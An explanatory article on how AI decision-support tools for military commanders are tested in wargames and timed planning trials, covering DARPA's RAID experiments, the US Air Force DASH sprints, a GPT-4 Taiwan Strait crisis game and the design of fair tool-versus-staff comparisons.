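# Testing AI decision-support systems in wargames with human players

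## What these wargames are and what they test

A decision-support system is software that estimates, predicts or recommends, but leaves the decision to a person. Military versions locate enemy units, draft plans or summarize more reports than a staff could read. A wargame is a model of a conflict in which people play the commanders and their choices affect what happens next. In a wargame that tests a decision-support system, a commander uses the software while fighting a simulated battle against people who are trying to win, and observers record how well the commander does.

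Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, devised the modern wargame in the 1820s, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), and armies have since used it to train officers and try out plans. Testing advisory software in wargames is recent. The best-documented case is RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2004 to 2008.

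### What counts as a wargame

The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of a wargame. Its working definition is a scenario-based model of warfare in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. The American wargame designer Peter Perla, in a definition reproduced in Wargame Developments' *Wargaming*, adds that no actual military forces take part and that the players represent opposing sides.

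The condition about opposing sides matters most for testing a tool, but not everyone requires it. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires human decisions, friction and consequences, but the friction may come from a live adversary, scripted events, scarce resources or bad information. By that standard, a staff that plans a convoy while an organiser feeds it prepared setbacks is playing a wargame. Such a game is a weak test of the tool, though, because whoever wrote the setbacks wrote them before seeing what the tool would recommend.

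Several other kinds of test resemble these wargames, including combat simulations that can run a whole battle without human players. NATO Allied Command Transformation classes an event as simulation-assisted analysis, not a wargame, if an automated system makes the decisions. The same software can still be used in a wargame to calculate who hits whom while people give the orders. Unattended runs are repeatable in a way that wargames never are, but they have no human commander whom the AI's advice could help or mislead.

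A live exercise puts real soldiers and equipment in the field. Participants mostly show how well they follow their training and procedures, while wargame players are free to try unusual approaches. In July 2026 the US Army took an experimental planning tool, COA-GPT, to its largest experimental exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, stresses soldiers' feedback and gives no result against an opposing force. The distinction between exercises and wargames is not always clear, and the UK handbook calls the US Navy's fleet manoeuvres between the world wars "live wargames".

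Surveys cost less than wargames. A researcher gives officers a written scenario with a machine's recommendation and asks whether they would follow it. Large samples are easy to get, but the scenario ends once the officers answer. Rex Brynen, a McGill University professor quoted in the UK handbook, doesn't count structured discussions as games if they lack adversarial play and consequences over time. Surveys lack both too. An officer who accepts bad advice in a survey doesn't face a resulting ambush, and so has no chance to become warier of the next recommendation.

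A software benchmark removes the user as well. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored nine language models on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945. The rubric covers target selection, resource allocation, timing and force preservation, with separate measures for compliance with the laws of war. To imitate the confusion of battle, the researchers deleted between 20 and 80 per cent of the tactical information, or planted conflicting reports from sources that looked credible. Every model faced the same problems, so their results can be compared directly. Small models suited to field hardware gave unlawful recommendations at rates approaching 70 per cent. But the designers chose the false reports, and nobody adjusts them after seeing which kinds mislead a particular model.

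### The tool and its user

Current tools do different jobs. An estimator uses reports to infer where the enemy is and what it will probably do. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes an estimator called RAID, which showed predicted enemy movements on map overlays, with alerts about likely decoys and feints. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) sketches a similar modern system that combines intercepted communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social media posts to produce a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of collateral damage.

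A course-of-action generator proposes plans, called courses of action, for using one's forces to reach an objective. A staff normally drafts several and compares them. COA-GPT does both, and planners can show it what they intend by drawing on a shared map. The Army hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) lists supervised learning, deep neural networks and reinforcement learning among the methods that researchers have applied to military decisions, and describes large language models as a newer way to produce plans quickly.

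A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text to produce text, and an assistant built on one will answer almost anything an officer types. In January 2026 the US Department of War was rolling out such an assistant, GenAI.mil, to roughly three million military and civilian personnel, according to Newsmax's *Military Officials* (2026), which relays a NewsNation report. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting platform, reportedly incorporates Anthropic's model Claude. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work by researchers who see value in LLMs for decision support only as aids to a human operator.

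Some of these jobs are easier to evaluate than others. Observers can check an estimate of enemy positions against where the enemy units were, but they have no correct answer to compare a plan with, because its value depends on how the enemy responds. A general assistant is also hard to evaluate because each user may ask it a different question.

With all of these tools, a person decides whether to act on the output. In a hypothetical case, a tool gives sound advice on 80 decisions out of 100. A commander who always follows it decides well 80 times. A second commander spots 15 of the 20 errors and finds better options, but wrongly overrules 5 sound recommendations, and so decides well 90 times. A third corrects only 5 errors and wrongly overrules 25 sound recommendations, and so decides well 60 times. The tool is the same in all three cases, but its 80 per cent accuracy predicts only the first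 commander's results.

The commander and the system also influence each other. RAID used the commander's priorities and key objectives in its calculations, so a vague commander could get worse predictions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems structure a decision before the human enters it, because the officer picks from a list and may never think of an option that the software left out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that LLMs can make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations by stating errors confidently or inventing justifications. This can lead to automation bias, the habit of accepting machine advice that one should reject. CSET therefore asks what the human-machine team can and cannot do "as a single system", and a wargame is one of the few tests that include the whole team.

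### The cells, and one turn of play

Wargame players usually work in groups called cells. Blue is the friendly side, and its commander has the AI tool. Red is the enemy side, or opposing force. A neutral control cell briefs both sides, enforces the rules and protects the test from leaks and breakdowns. Ownby and Kott call it the White cell, which can be confusing because the UK handbook uses white for political organisations, diplomats and humanitarian bodies. For the RAID games, *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) describes a Red cell of typically five or six retired officers specially trained to play the enemy, and a control cell of three to five people.

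That Red cell was in free play, choosing its own actions rather than following a script. NATO Allied Command Transformation notes that in many wargames the director partly or wholly controls the opposing force, so that the game reaches the points its sponsor wants to examine. This makes sense in training, but in a test of a tool it can hide a weakness that a free opponent would have exploited.

Suppose Blue must hold a small town for two hours and Red wants to get into it. At the start of a turn, Blue sees what the scenario allows, such as a drone's view of the northern approach and patchy reports from the south. The tool takes in the same data, updates its estimate of Red's position and intentions, and recommends an action, such as moving the reserve platoon north. (In the early RAID games, play stopped every 15 minutes for new predictions, and the commander could ask for more in between.)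 The commander may accept, change or ignore the advice, then gives orders to the operators who move Blue's simulated units.

Meanwhile, Red makes its moves from another room, using what its own scouts can see. The next step is adjudication, which means deciding the results of the players' moves. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes several types. In free adjudication, experienced umpires use their judgement, and in rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the results. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets an umpire overrule them, and in consensual adjudication, the players and umpires agree on what would have happened. In RAID, the simulator adjudicated combat by checking lines of sight and using probability tables to work out hits and casualties.

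The results become the next turn's observations, and this feedback is a large part of what a wargame adds. If the reserve went north on bad advice, Blue can now see more of the north and less of the south, and the tool bases its next estimate on that uneven information. The error can grow over later turns, or an alert commander can notice it and recover, whereas a test made of separate questions would only record a single error.

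### Why the opponent matters

Suppose Red now parks a dozen dummy vehicles in an orchard north of the town. The drone reports a column of armour, the estimate shifts north, and the tool recommends sending the reserve to meet the column. Red then attacks from the south. The software has not malfunctioned, since its recommendation may well have been right if the vehicles had been real. Red chose part of the tool's input in order to cause a mistake it could exploit.

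Most forecasting software predicts things, such as storms, that do not react to the prediction, but a military opponent can. CSET separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are both lacking, and it names deception among the things that skew military data. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015), which sets out the thinking behind RAID, describes battlefield knowledge as limited by "purposeful, continuous, aggressive, intelligent concealment and deception", in addition to the usual late and faulty reports. Dummy vehicles are an old method of deception, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways list spoofed sensor data and corrupted training data as newer ones.

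An error rate measured on randomly chosen situations can understate how often a tool will fail against a capable opponent. If a tool goes badly wrong in 2 of 100 possible situations, a test that draws situations at random will put its failure rate at about 2 per cent. A Red cell that discovers those two situations will try to bring them about in every game, and how often it succeeds will depend on how hard they are to arrange.

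How hard a wargame tests a tool depends on the people in the cell. According to both handbooks, wargames are only as good as their participants. If six retired officers fail to fool a tool, others might still succeed, because the officers may not have thought of a deception that would work.

### What such a game can answer

A wargame of this kind can test whether the tool is better than what it replaces, whether an opponent can make it fail, and whether the user handles its errors well.

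The wargames that defence ministries use when buying equipment offer a precedent for comparing a tool with what it replaces. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) describe these procurement games in *AI and Wargaming*, a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, as the most constrained type, in which the organisers control the scenario tightly and repeat it many times to measure the differences between a few options. They write that organisers would ideally test new equipment with old doctrine, old equipment with new doctrine, and both changes together. The same approach suits an advisory tool, because a staff that receives one often reorganises its work around it, and an improvement might come from the reorganisation.

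Repetition matters because wargame results vary. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that no two games are the same, even from an identical start, and that a game can show that an outcome is plausible without showing that it is probable. One Blue victory with the tool therefore provides almost no evidence that the tool helps. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that wargames are not validation tools by themselves, though they can be valuable parts of a validation process.

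A single game can show that the tool can be broken. If Red draws the reserve into the orchard once, the weakness exists, and further games are needed only to learn how often the trick works and against whom. Red is more likely to break the tool if it knows about the tool and has had time to prepare. But a fair comparison of play with and without the tool is easier when Red does not know whether Blue has it, since Red might otherwise play differently.

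To judge how well a commander handles the tool's errors, observers have to examine individual recommendations. For each one, they need to know what the tool advised, what information the commander had, what the commander did, and what was true on the map at the time, which the control cell can see and Blue cannot. The tool also has to be wrong occasionally. If all its advice is good, Blue may win easily, but the observers won't learn how its commander responds to bad advice.

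## Timed planning trials and what a live opponent adds

A simpler test than a wargame is to give people and software the same planning problem, time them and score their plans. The US Air Force ran three such trials in 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Press reports call them wargames, and they did use simulated battles, but neither those reports nor the Air Force's releases describe an opposing player who could respond to the plans.

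Each trial lasted two weeks, took place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, and dealt with one kind of decision. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the sequence. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre, first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, which gave the Air Force a baseline. Software teams watched them, wrote tools for that decision, and tested the tools in similar scenarios while the operators suggested fixes.

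This sequence favours the tools in two ways. The operators have had more practice at the task by the time they use the tools, and the developers have built the tools for scenarios much like those in the test. A tool fitted to the problems of one fortnight might do worse on different problems later.

### DASH-1 and DASH-2

Most of the published results come from Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first trial, held in April. US and Canadian battle managers worked with five coding teams, four from industry and one from the Air Force. For each unit or event, they had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable, from striking a target to rescuing or resupplying someone.

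With the tools, the average decision took about a seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people did without it and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, the officer leading the project, said that machine errors were "on par with human error". Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* notes that all these figures came from an "initial analysis".

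DASH-2, held in July, focused on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a given target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. In the scenario, Blue aircraft crossed to the Red side, bombed or shot down their targets and left. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the available weapons included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities. One battle manager said he automatically thought of a familiar reconnaissance plane when a satellite might have done the job without risking a crew. A tool that lists unfamiliar options could help such an operator even if it saved no time.

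The trial compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, and were about as accurate as those teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent.

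A tool that matches human accuracy still produces many invalid options at this volume. If 70 per cent of 300 options are valid, 90 are not. The tools ranked their options, so nobody had to read all 300. The useful figure is therefore how often the top few are valid, which Henley does not give.

The speed figures for DASH-2 also depend on what one counts. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the project, said the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten plans in about eight seconds. That makes the software 120 times faster per batch and 400 times faster per plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the per-plan figure. If an operator then needs five minutes to check the ten plans, most of the 400-fold advantage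 disappears.

The machine's plans do need checking. Claude said they "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports his example, in which the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude partly blames the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the trials, told DefenseScoop that some DASH tools had given inaccurate answers because the Air Force hadn't supplied them with weather variables. A person considers the weather without being told to, so some of the apparent planning errors may have come from missing test data.

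Claude gave no error rate, and the human plans may have been just as flawed, so he doesn't necessarily contradict Henley. But two sets of plans with the same error rate are not necessarily equally safe to use. A commander can quickly reject an absurd plan, but noticing that a plan uses the wrong sensor for the weather takes expertise and time, and getting ten plans in eight seconds encourages the user to hurry.

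### DASH-3

In September 2025 the Air Force moved on to trials of complete plans. For example, a bomber might approach a target from several directions, each of which carries its own risks and requires different refuelling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defences. US, Canadian and British operators took part, alongside six companies and an Air Force software team. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was adrift.

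Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid. Ohlund added that his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

Ohlund gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, giving them an hour to solve problems that involved several military services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, though Ohlund told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*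 that the group mixed younger and senior operators. The operators normally worked with real performance data on classified networks, but here they had unclassified approximations. The 48 per cent therefore comes from people doing an unfamiliar job with unfamiliar data, and a practised staff might score much higher.

Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of this, while the best software retained all of it. That advantage would matter in war, where staffs also have to absorb long documents. But the developers of the 97 per cent tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form their software could use. The comparison of one minute with 19 excludes this work, which someone would have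 to repeat in a campaign whenever the information changed.

The 97 per cent score belongs to the best of six tools, so luck may have raised it. If six tools each produced valid plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges marked 20 plans from each, the luckiest would score about 91 per cent on average. Luck on this scale can't account for a gap of 49 points, so the best tool very probably did outscore these operators on these problems. Its 97 per cent is still likely to overstate how good it is, and the usual remedy is to run the winner again on new problems. The score is also little guide to the other five tools, whose results the Air Force did not release with it.

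The score also measures the software alone. The first section's hypothetical commanders got very different results from the same tool, and the DASH-3 figures do not show how often operators using the tool ended up with a valid plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point, which means someone still had to finish them.

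### The judges and the missing opponent

The 97 and 48 per cent figures depend on how the judges decided which plans were valid. Henley does not name the judges or define "viable and tactically valid", and Breaking Defense says only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. If they did, their opinion of AI could have affected the marks in either direction, so a careful trial hides the source of each plan from the judges.

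Neither account mentions a live opponent playing Red. In DASH-3, a human organiser introduced the bad weather that closed an airfield by hand, because the simulation could not fully represent weather. Neither account reports anyone introducing an enemy reaction in this way, such as a commander moving his missiles when he saw the bombers coming. A plan therefore seems to have counted as "valid" if it looked sound to a qualified reader, before anyone tried to defeat it.

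Finney said that the Air Force's aim in DASH was to show that the process had improved, not that one company's product beat another's. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The follow-up trials of 2026 have made the task more complex. In May the Air Force linked the tools for three decisions that it had tested separately. Henley (2026) writes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators acted as "expert evaluators", looking for faults in the software's logic while the developers sat directly behind them. That arrangement helps developers fix software quickly but is a poor way to get an impartial verdict. One captain said that his team could now finish five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund told DefenseScoop's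 *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that data analysis was continuing.

A later DASH trial, which the Air Force reported in September 2026, dealt more closely with opponents. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, Ohlund says that the experiment focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and that the series is "moving beyond simple, reactive scenarios" to problems with no perfect answer. The article gives no performance figures. It again describes no live Red, so it is unclear whether anyone played the other side.

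### The Taiwan Strait game

An earlier and much smaller experiment included an opponent who responded. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait, run by George Mason University's National Security Institute in December 2023. Two American councils, each with nine senior officials, faced the same events. People with government or national security experience played the officials on one council. GPT-4, an OpenAI LLM with no special training for the task, played all nine officials on the other and also gave a joint recommendation.

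One human team played China, responding to each council separately over three turns of about 40 minutes. Under the rules, the president accepted every recommendation and the government carried it out faithfully. The game therefore tested GPT-4's advice without the human judgement that would normally filter it.

The crisis began when an American destroyer, the USS Barry, broke down and Chinese vessels surrounded it. The human council ordered the fleet to reach the ship, using lethal force if necessary. GPT-4's response limited the fleet to defensive action and proposed high-level diplomacy. China then threatened trade routes. The human players remembered how the US Navy had protected tankers in the 1980s, and they prepared to escort merchant ships through the strait. They also ordered a covert cyber operation against Chinese jamming. GPT-4 recommended help with Taiwan's cyber defences, limited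 trade restrictions and sanctions on the Chinese commanders involved.

In the last turn, Chinese troops gathered near Kinmen and Matsu, two small island groups that Taiwan holds close to the mainland. The human council concluded that it couldn't defend them and did not authorise force to do so. But it recommended massive sanctions on whole sectors of China's economy, told China that it would treat an attack on an American satellite as an act of war, and promised to defend Taiwan's main island. GPT-4 was firmer about the small islands than before, raising military readiness and preparing a rapid response.

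The China team backed down against the human council and left Kinmen and Matsu alone, even though that council had decided not to fight for them. Against the GPT-4 council, which was preparing to respond there, it invaded the islands and kept up its blockade, in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan. The debriefs indicated that the team had judged the human council more serious and more willing to use force. GPT-4 changed its tone too late to alter the impression its earlier caution had made.

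The China team was looking for signs of resolve and did not find them in GPT-4's long list of sensible measures. A panel marking the plans on paper, however, could easily have preferred GPT-4's, because its lists were broader and better organised. They included evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a public communications strategy, none of which the human council had thought of. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if someone had suggested them.

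The game is an example of an opponent responding to an adviser's style, including what the adviser's earlier choices seemed to reveal about its later ones. It does not show that cautious AI advice generally encourages opponents to attack. The China team made broadly the same moves against both councils until the final turn, so the contrast rests on one decision in each game. If China's players would have attacked half the time whichever council they faced, they would still have attacked GPT-4 but not the humans in a quarter of such paired games, and the two results would have differed in half of them.

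Repeating the game with the same people would not solve every problem. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that the game lacked a robust control, that the China team was not fully separated from the human council's discussions, and that Americans playing China may have reasoned like Americans. The China players probably also knew which council was the AI, and may have felt freer to attack software than to attack their colleagues. Because they faced both councils at once, GPT-4 may have looked timid mainly in comparison with the human council.

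The apparent advantage of toughness depends on who was playing Red, the China team. The human council was about to send escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, and this China team gave way. A bolder or more frightened team might have opened fire, which would have made GPT-4's restrained advice look better. The model dates from 2023, and Jaffer and Jones note that different prompts might have made its recommendations more or less aggressive.

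### What a planning trial can measure

A planning trial can measure how quickly a tool works, how many options it offers and whether it covers everything in the commander's instructions. It can also catch any error that a judge can identify from the plan and the available facts, such as an aircraft without enough fuel or a heat-seeking weapon under cloud. These checks are worth doing first, because there is little point in asking retired officers to counter plans that would fail even without an opponent. Repeating the same problem with many operators and tools is also far cheaper in a trial than in a wargame.

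How well a plan works against an enemy is harder to measure this way. Suppose Blue's bombers can take a northern or a southern route, and Red can place its one missile battery on either. The northern route succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the battery is in the south and 40 per cent if it is in the north. The southern route succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the battery is in the north and 30 per cent if it is in the south. One tool always recommends the northern route, and another effectively picks a route at random, with equal odds.

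If the organisers fix the battery in the south, the first tool succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. If a live Red chooses the position instead, it notices the pattern in the first tool's routes after a few raids and moves the battery north, and that tool's success rate drops to 40 per cent. The second tool stays at 60 per cent wherever Red puts the battery. Organisers relying on the fixed trial would have picked the wrong tool, and judges who asked only whether each route was viable would have passed both.

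The value of speed also depends on the opponent. A plan that arrives 18 minutes sooner helps a great deal if Red would have moved in those 18 minutes, but much less if Red is waiting for Blue to commit. Similarly, a large menu of options helps if Red blocks the first choice and Blue can switch to another in time. DASH-3 measured how fast the options appeared, but not whether they were still good once an enemy had reacted.

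Jaffer and Jones suggest a game that would begin to measure this, in which two human councils play against each other and only one uses an AI assistant. That council would filter the assistant's advice, as people do in real use, and the opposing council would try to make it fail.

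## Setting up a fair comparison between tool and human staff

Jaffer and Jones propose a game in which only one of two councils has an AI assistant. But the councils would also consist of different people, so the more skilled council might win whether or not the assistant helped. The 2005 RAID experiments avoided this problem by having the same commander fight the same battle twice, once with the software and once with a human staff.

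DARPA started RAID in the autumn of 2004 and divided it into three one-year phases. Funding for the later phases depended on results, according to the programme goals reproduced with Alexander Kott's *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy's) Mind* (2008). Kott managed the programme, and most of what is public about its design comes from him and his co-authors. The key goal in every phase was for a small staff with RAID to score as high as a larger staff without it. A draw therefore counted as a success, because it would mean that fewer people could do the same work with the software.

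RAID had two main modules. The adversarial reasoning module predicted what Red would do. One part inferred the fighters' emotions and goals from their behaviour, for example whether a team was demoralised or determined. Another part constructed sequences of Blue actions, Red replies and Blue responses, then grouped related sequences into clusters, because searching every individual move would have taken far too long. This produced predictions for Red and, as a by-product, recommendations for Blue. The deception reasoning module looked for feints, decoys and hidden units, considering the drawbacks of a deception for Red and what Red would gain if it worked. It passed the probable positions of unseen units to the adversarial reasoning module.

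### The 2005 games

Ownby and Kott describe battles between a Blue company and a Red force of insurgents. Blue had five Stryker armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers. Red had 20 teams of three fighters with rifles and rocket launchers. In one type of mission, Blue had to protect four buildings. Red sometimes attacked all of them and sometimes only one or two, and the Blue commander occasionally left one undefended to protect the others better. A game took about two hours and covered one square kilometre of a city.

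The Blue commander had RAID in test games and a human staff in control games. The staff, two operations experts and two intelligence experts, made the same kinds of predictions and recommendations as RAID and shared them on an electronic whiteboard. In both kinds of game, the commander gave orders to four operators, three of whom moved a platoon each while the fourth moved the Strykers. The Red cell, physically separate from Blue, had a commander and four operators. The battle ran on the OneSAF Testbed, an Army simulation.

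A control cell monitored all communications and collected an outline of each commander's plan before play. A data cell recorded the scores and predictions. The organisers also told some Red teams to act out particular emotions and log how they did so, so that the data collectors could check RAID's estimates of morale against a known answer.

RAID's battles were small enough to repeat, and the organisers could run two or three in a day. CNA, an American research organisation, argues that a single large multiplayer wargame costs too much and happens too rarely to test a hypothesis. It recommends simpler games that teams can play many times. One example is SCUDHunt, a much less detailed game than RAID's battles, in which players place sensors on a gridded map to find hidden missile launchers.

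### Keeping the two halves comparable

Both games in each pair had the same Blue commander, mission and starting positions. If different commanders had played the two games, RAID could have won a pair by getting the better commander. An easier mission could also have made either adviser look good.

However, replaying a battle gives the commander practice. Kass calls this a learning effect in *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008). The DASH trials had the same weakness. RAID's organisers left several days between the two halves of a pair so that the commander would remember less, and they did not tell him which half he was playing. They also varied whether RAID came first or second.

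Suppose a second attempt at a battle scores six points higher with either adviser. If RAID always came second, its score would be six points too high in every pair. Putting it second in half the pairs would cancel the effect on average. Each of the two experiments in 2005 had nine valid pairs, so the most even split was five and four, which would leave an error of two-thirds of a point in the average difference.

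Varying the order works less well if one adviser teaches the commander more than the other. Blue commanders said RAID's recommended moves helped convey the importance of timing and synchronisation. A commander who learned this from RAID might have applied it when later replaying the battle with a staff, making RAID's advantage look smaller than it was.

The organisers did not tell the Red cell whether it was playing a test game or a control game, so that it would play the same way in both. In exit interviews, the Red players said they could not tell the difference. A stricter check would be to ask each player after every game to guess which kind it had been. If the guesses were right much more than half the time, something must have revealed the answer.

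The Blue commander could see whether his adviser was a computer or four people, so his enthusiasm or scepticism could have affected the results. Organisers can hide the source of advice more completely when judges mark finished plans. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* describes such a test of CADET, an earlier tool that filled in the details of Army battle plans. Nine officers marked plans for five scenarios without knowing which came from CADET and which from other officers. CADET averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the humans 4.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

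That test was well blinded, but it had no live opponent. The judges thought CADET's plans anticipated the enemy several moves ahead, but the program did not look ahead. It applied stored rules about likely enemy reactions and filled in a strategy that a human had already chosen. A Red cell would have had a chance to exploit this.

The organisers also gave RAID and the human staff the same information. If only the staff had heard about an ambush, the game would have compared sources as well as reasoning. RAID could only use machine-readable data, so the organisers built a translator between it and the simulator. In a real battle, a staff would also hear voices on the radio, which RAID could not interpret, so the staff may have more information than RAID outside the game.

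Even recording the results can favour one side. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) reports that RAID's estimates were logged automatically every minute, while the staff had to stop and enter theirs on a form about every 15 minutes. The organisers gave the staff software to speed this up, but the task still took their attention, which put them at a disadvantage to RAID.

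Finally, the organisers discarded a few pairs because of what Ownby and Kott call contamination. If a Red player overheard Blue's plan, for instance, the score would no longer fairly measure Blue's adviser, and the other game in the pair would have nothing to be compared with. But organisers need to reject a pair before they know its result, or they may be quicker to find fault with the games that their tool lost. In *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005), a chart of scores from the April 2005 experiment labels two pairs that are missing from the list of nine valid ones. With so few pairs, two exclusions could change the average noticeably.

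### From pairs to random groups

Kott and Milks describe a different design, in which each experiment had 20 to 30 games over about two weeks, with a different starting situation and mission for every game. The organisers divided the games at random into a test group and a control group, using experts' assessments to keep the groups roughly comparable. They also randomised which commander played each game and when. Kott and Milks date the experiments to 2004–2006, which includes the paired games, but their account fits the period after the first phase, because each side began with information on only 20 to 25 per cent of the opposing force.

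Replaying a battle is harder to justify when forces are hidden, because a commander may remember where the enemy was hiding at the start, even after several days. Using a new situation for every game removes this problem. Randomising the time slots also matters, because both sides improve over two weeks. If most of the test games came in the second week, the organisers could not separate RAID's effect from the effect of practice.

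Giving up pairing reduces precision. In the April 2005 pairs, the RAID and staff scores tended to rise and fall together, presumably because some missions were easier and some commanders better. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 5.2 points. If the same 18 scores had come from unrelated games, it would have been about 9.1. The number of games needed grows with the square of the spread, so an unpaired experiment would have needed about three times as many games for the same precision. By that estimate, 30 separate games were about as informative as five pairs. The calculation is rough because it uses only nine pairs, but the loss of precision was probably large.

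A compromise is to pair similar battles instead of identical ones. In both missions, Blue might defend four buildings against 20 teams, but on different streets and with different starting positions. The commander could not reuse what he remembered about the enemy's hiding places, and the comparison would keep some of the precision of pairing identical battles, depending on how well the organisers had matched the difficulty.

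### Full information and obedient commanders

In 2005, both sides knew the position, strength and movement of every unit, which Ownby and Kott compare to chess. They wanted to make the problem easier for immature software and to show that full knowledge of the battlefield does not guarantee success. With no hidden units to find, the deception module could only look for feints.

The arrangement probably favoured RAID. The human staff and players said that RAID kept track of all the teams without forgetting or overlooking any, which is most useful when every team is visible. An experienced intelligence officer might be better at working out where an unseen enemy would hide, but the 2005 games did not test that skill. Regular pauses for new predictions also reduced the harm from slow answers. RAID took an average of two minutes, and up to five, to calculate a prediction. In a moving battle,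 the situation could change a lot in that time.

The 2005 rules also required commanders in test games to follow RAID's general recommendations, deviating only as needed to carry them out. Otherwise, a sceptical commander could have ignored the software, and the scores would have reflected his own ability rather than RAID's advice. Kass lists actual use of the new capability as the first requirement of a valid experiment.

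As in the Taiwan Strait game, however, such a rule tests the advice more than the combination of adviser and decision-maker. Ownby and Kott give the rule only for RAID games. If commanders could reject the staff's advice, the two halves of a pair differed in how much freedom the commander had as well as in who advised him.

One solution is to play a third version of each battle, in which the commander has RAID but may overrule it. Suppose he scores 75 on average when he must follow RAID. If he averages 80 when he may overrule it, his judgement has added five points. If he averages 70, he is rejecting good advice too often, and training might help more than better software would.

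### The staff as a yardstick

Ownby and Kott acknowledge that a commander below battalion level would not normally have a dedicated staff during an urban battle. They added one because they needed something to compare RAID's predictions with.

A fixed standard would have been simpler, such as locating Red's teams to within 50 metres. But the same tool might meet this standard against a clumsy Red cell and fail against one that was good at hiding. Kott and Milks therefore compare the tool's error with that of an accepted standard, such as human experts. They express the requirement as:

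P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

RAID and the staff each estimate Red's actual situation, S. RAID's estimate is S′ and the staff's is S″. RAID passes if the probability that its error is smaller than the staff's exceeds a chosen minimum, θ. A better Red cell makes the problem harder for both, so the comparison should depend less on Red's skill.

Kott and Milks argue that the gap between the two errors stays roughly constant across opponents, provided that the tool and the staff always produce similar estimates. This strong condition fails if Red discovers a decoy that fools the tool but not the staff, or the reverse. The comparison therefore reduces the effect of the opponent's general skill but does not rule out a trick that works on only one of them.

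The formula also assumes that both estimates concern the same battle. In the randomised experiments, RAID and the staff advised in different battles, so the organisers could only compare their typical errors. Kott's article describes an arrangement that fits the formula better, in which RAID and a staff made independent predictions during the same games. This is the fairest test of accuracy because both predict the same Red moves, but it cannot show which adviser helps a commander more, since each battle has only one outcome.

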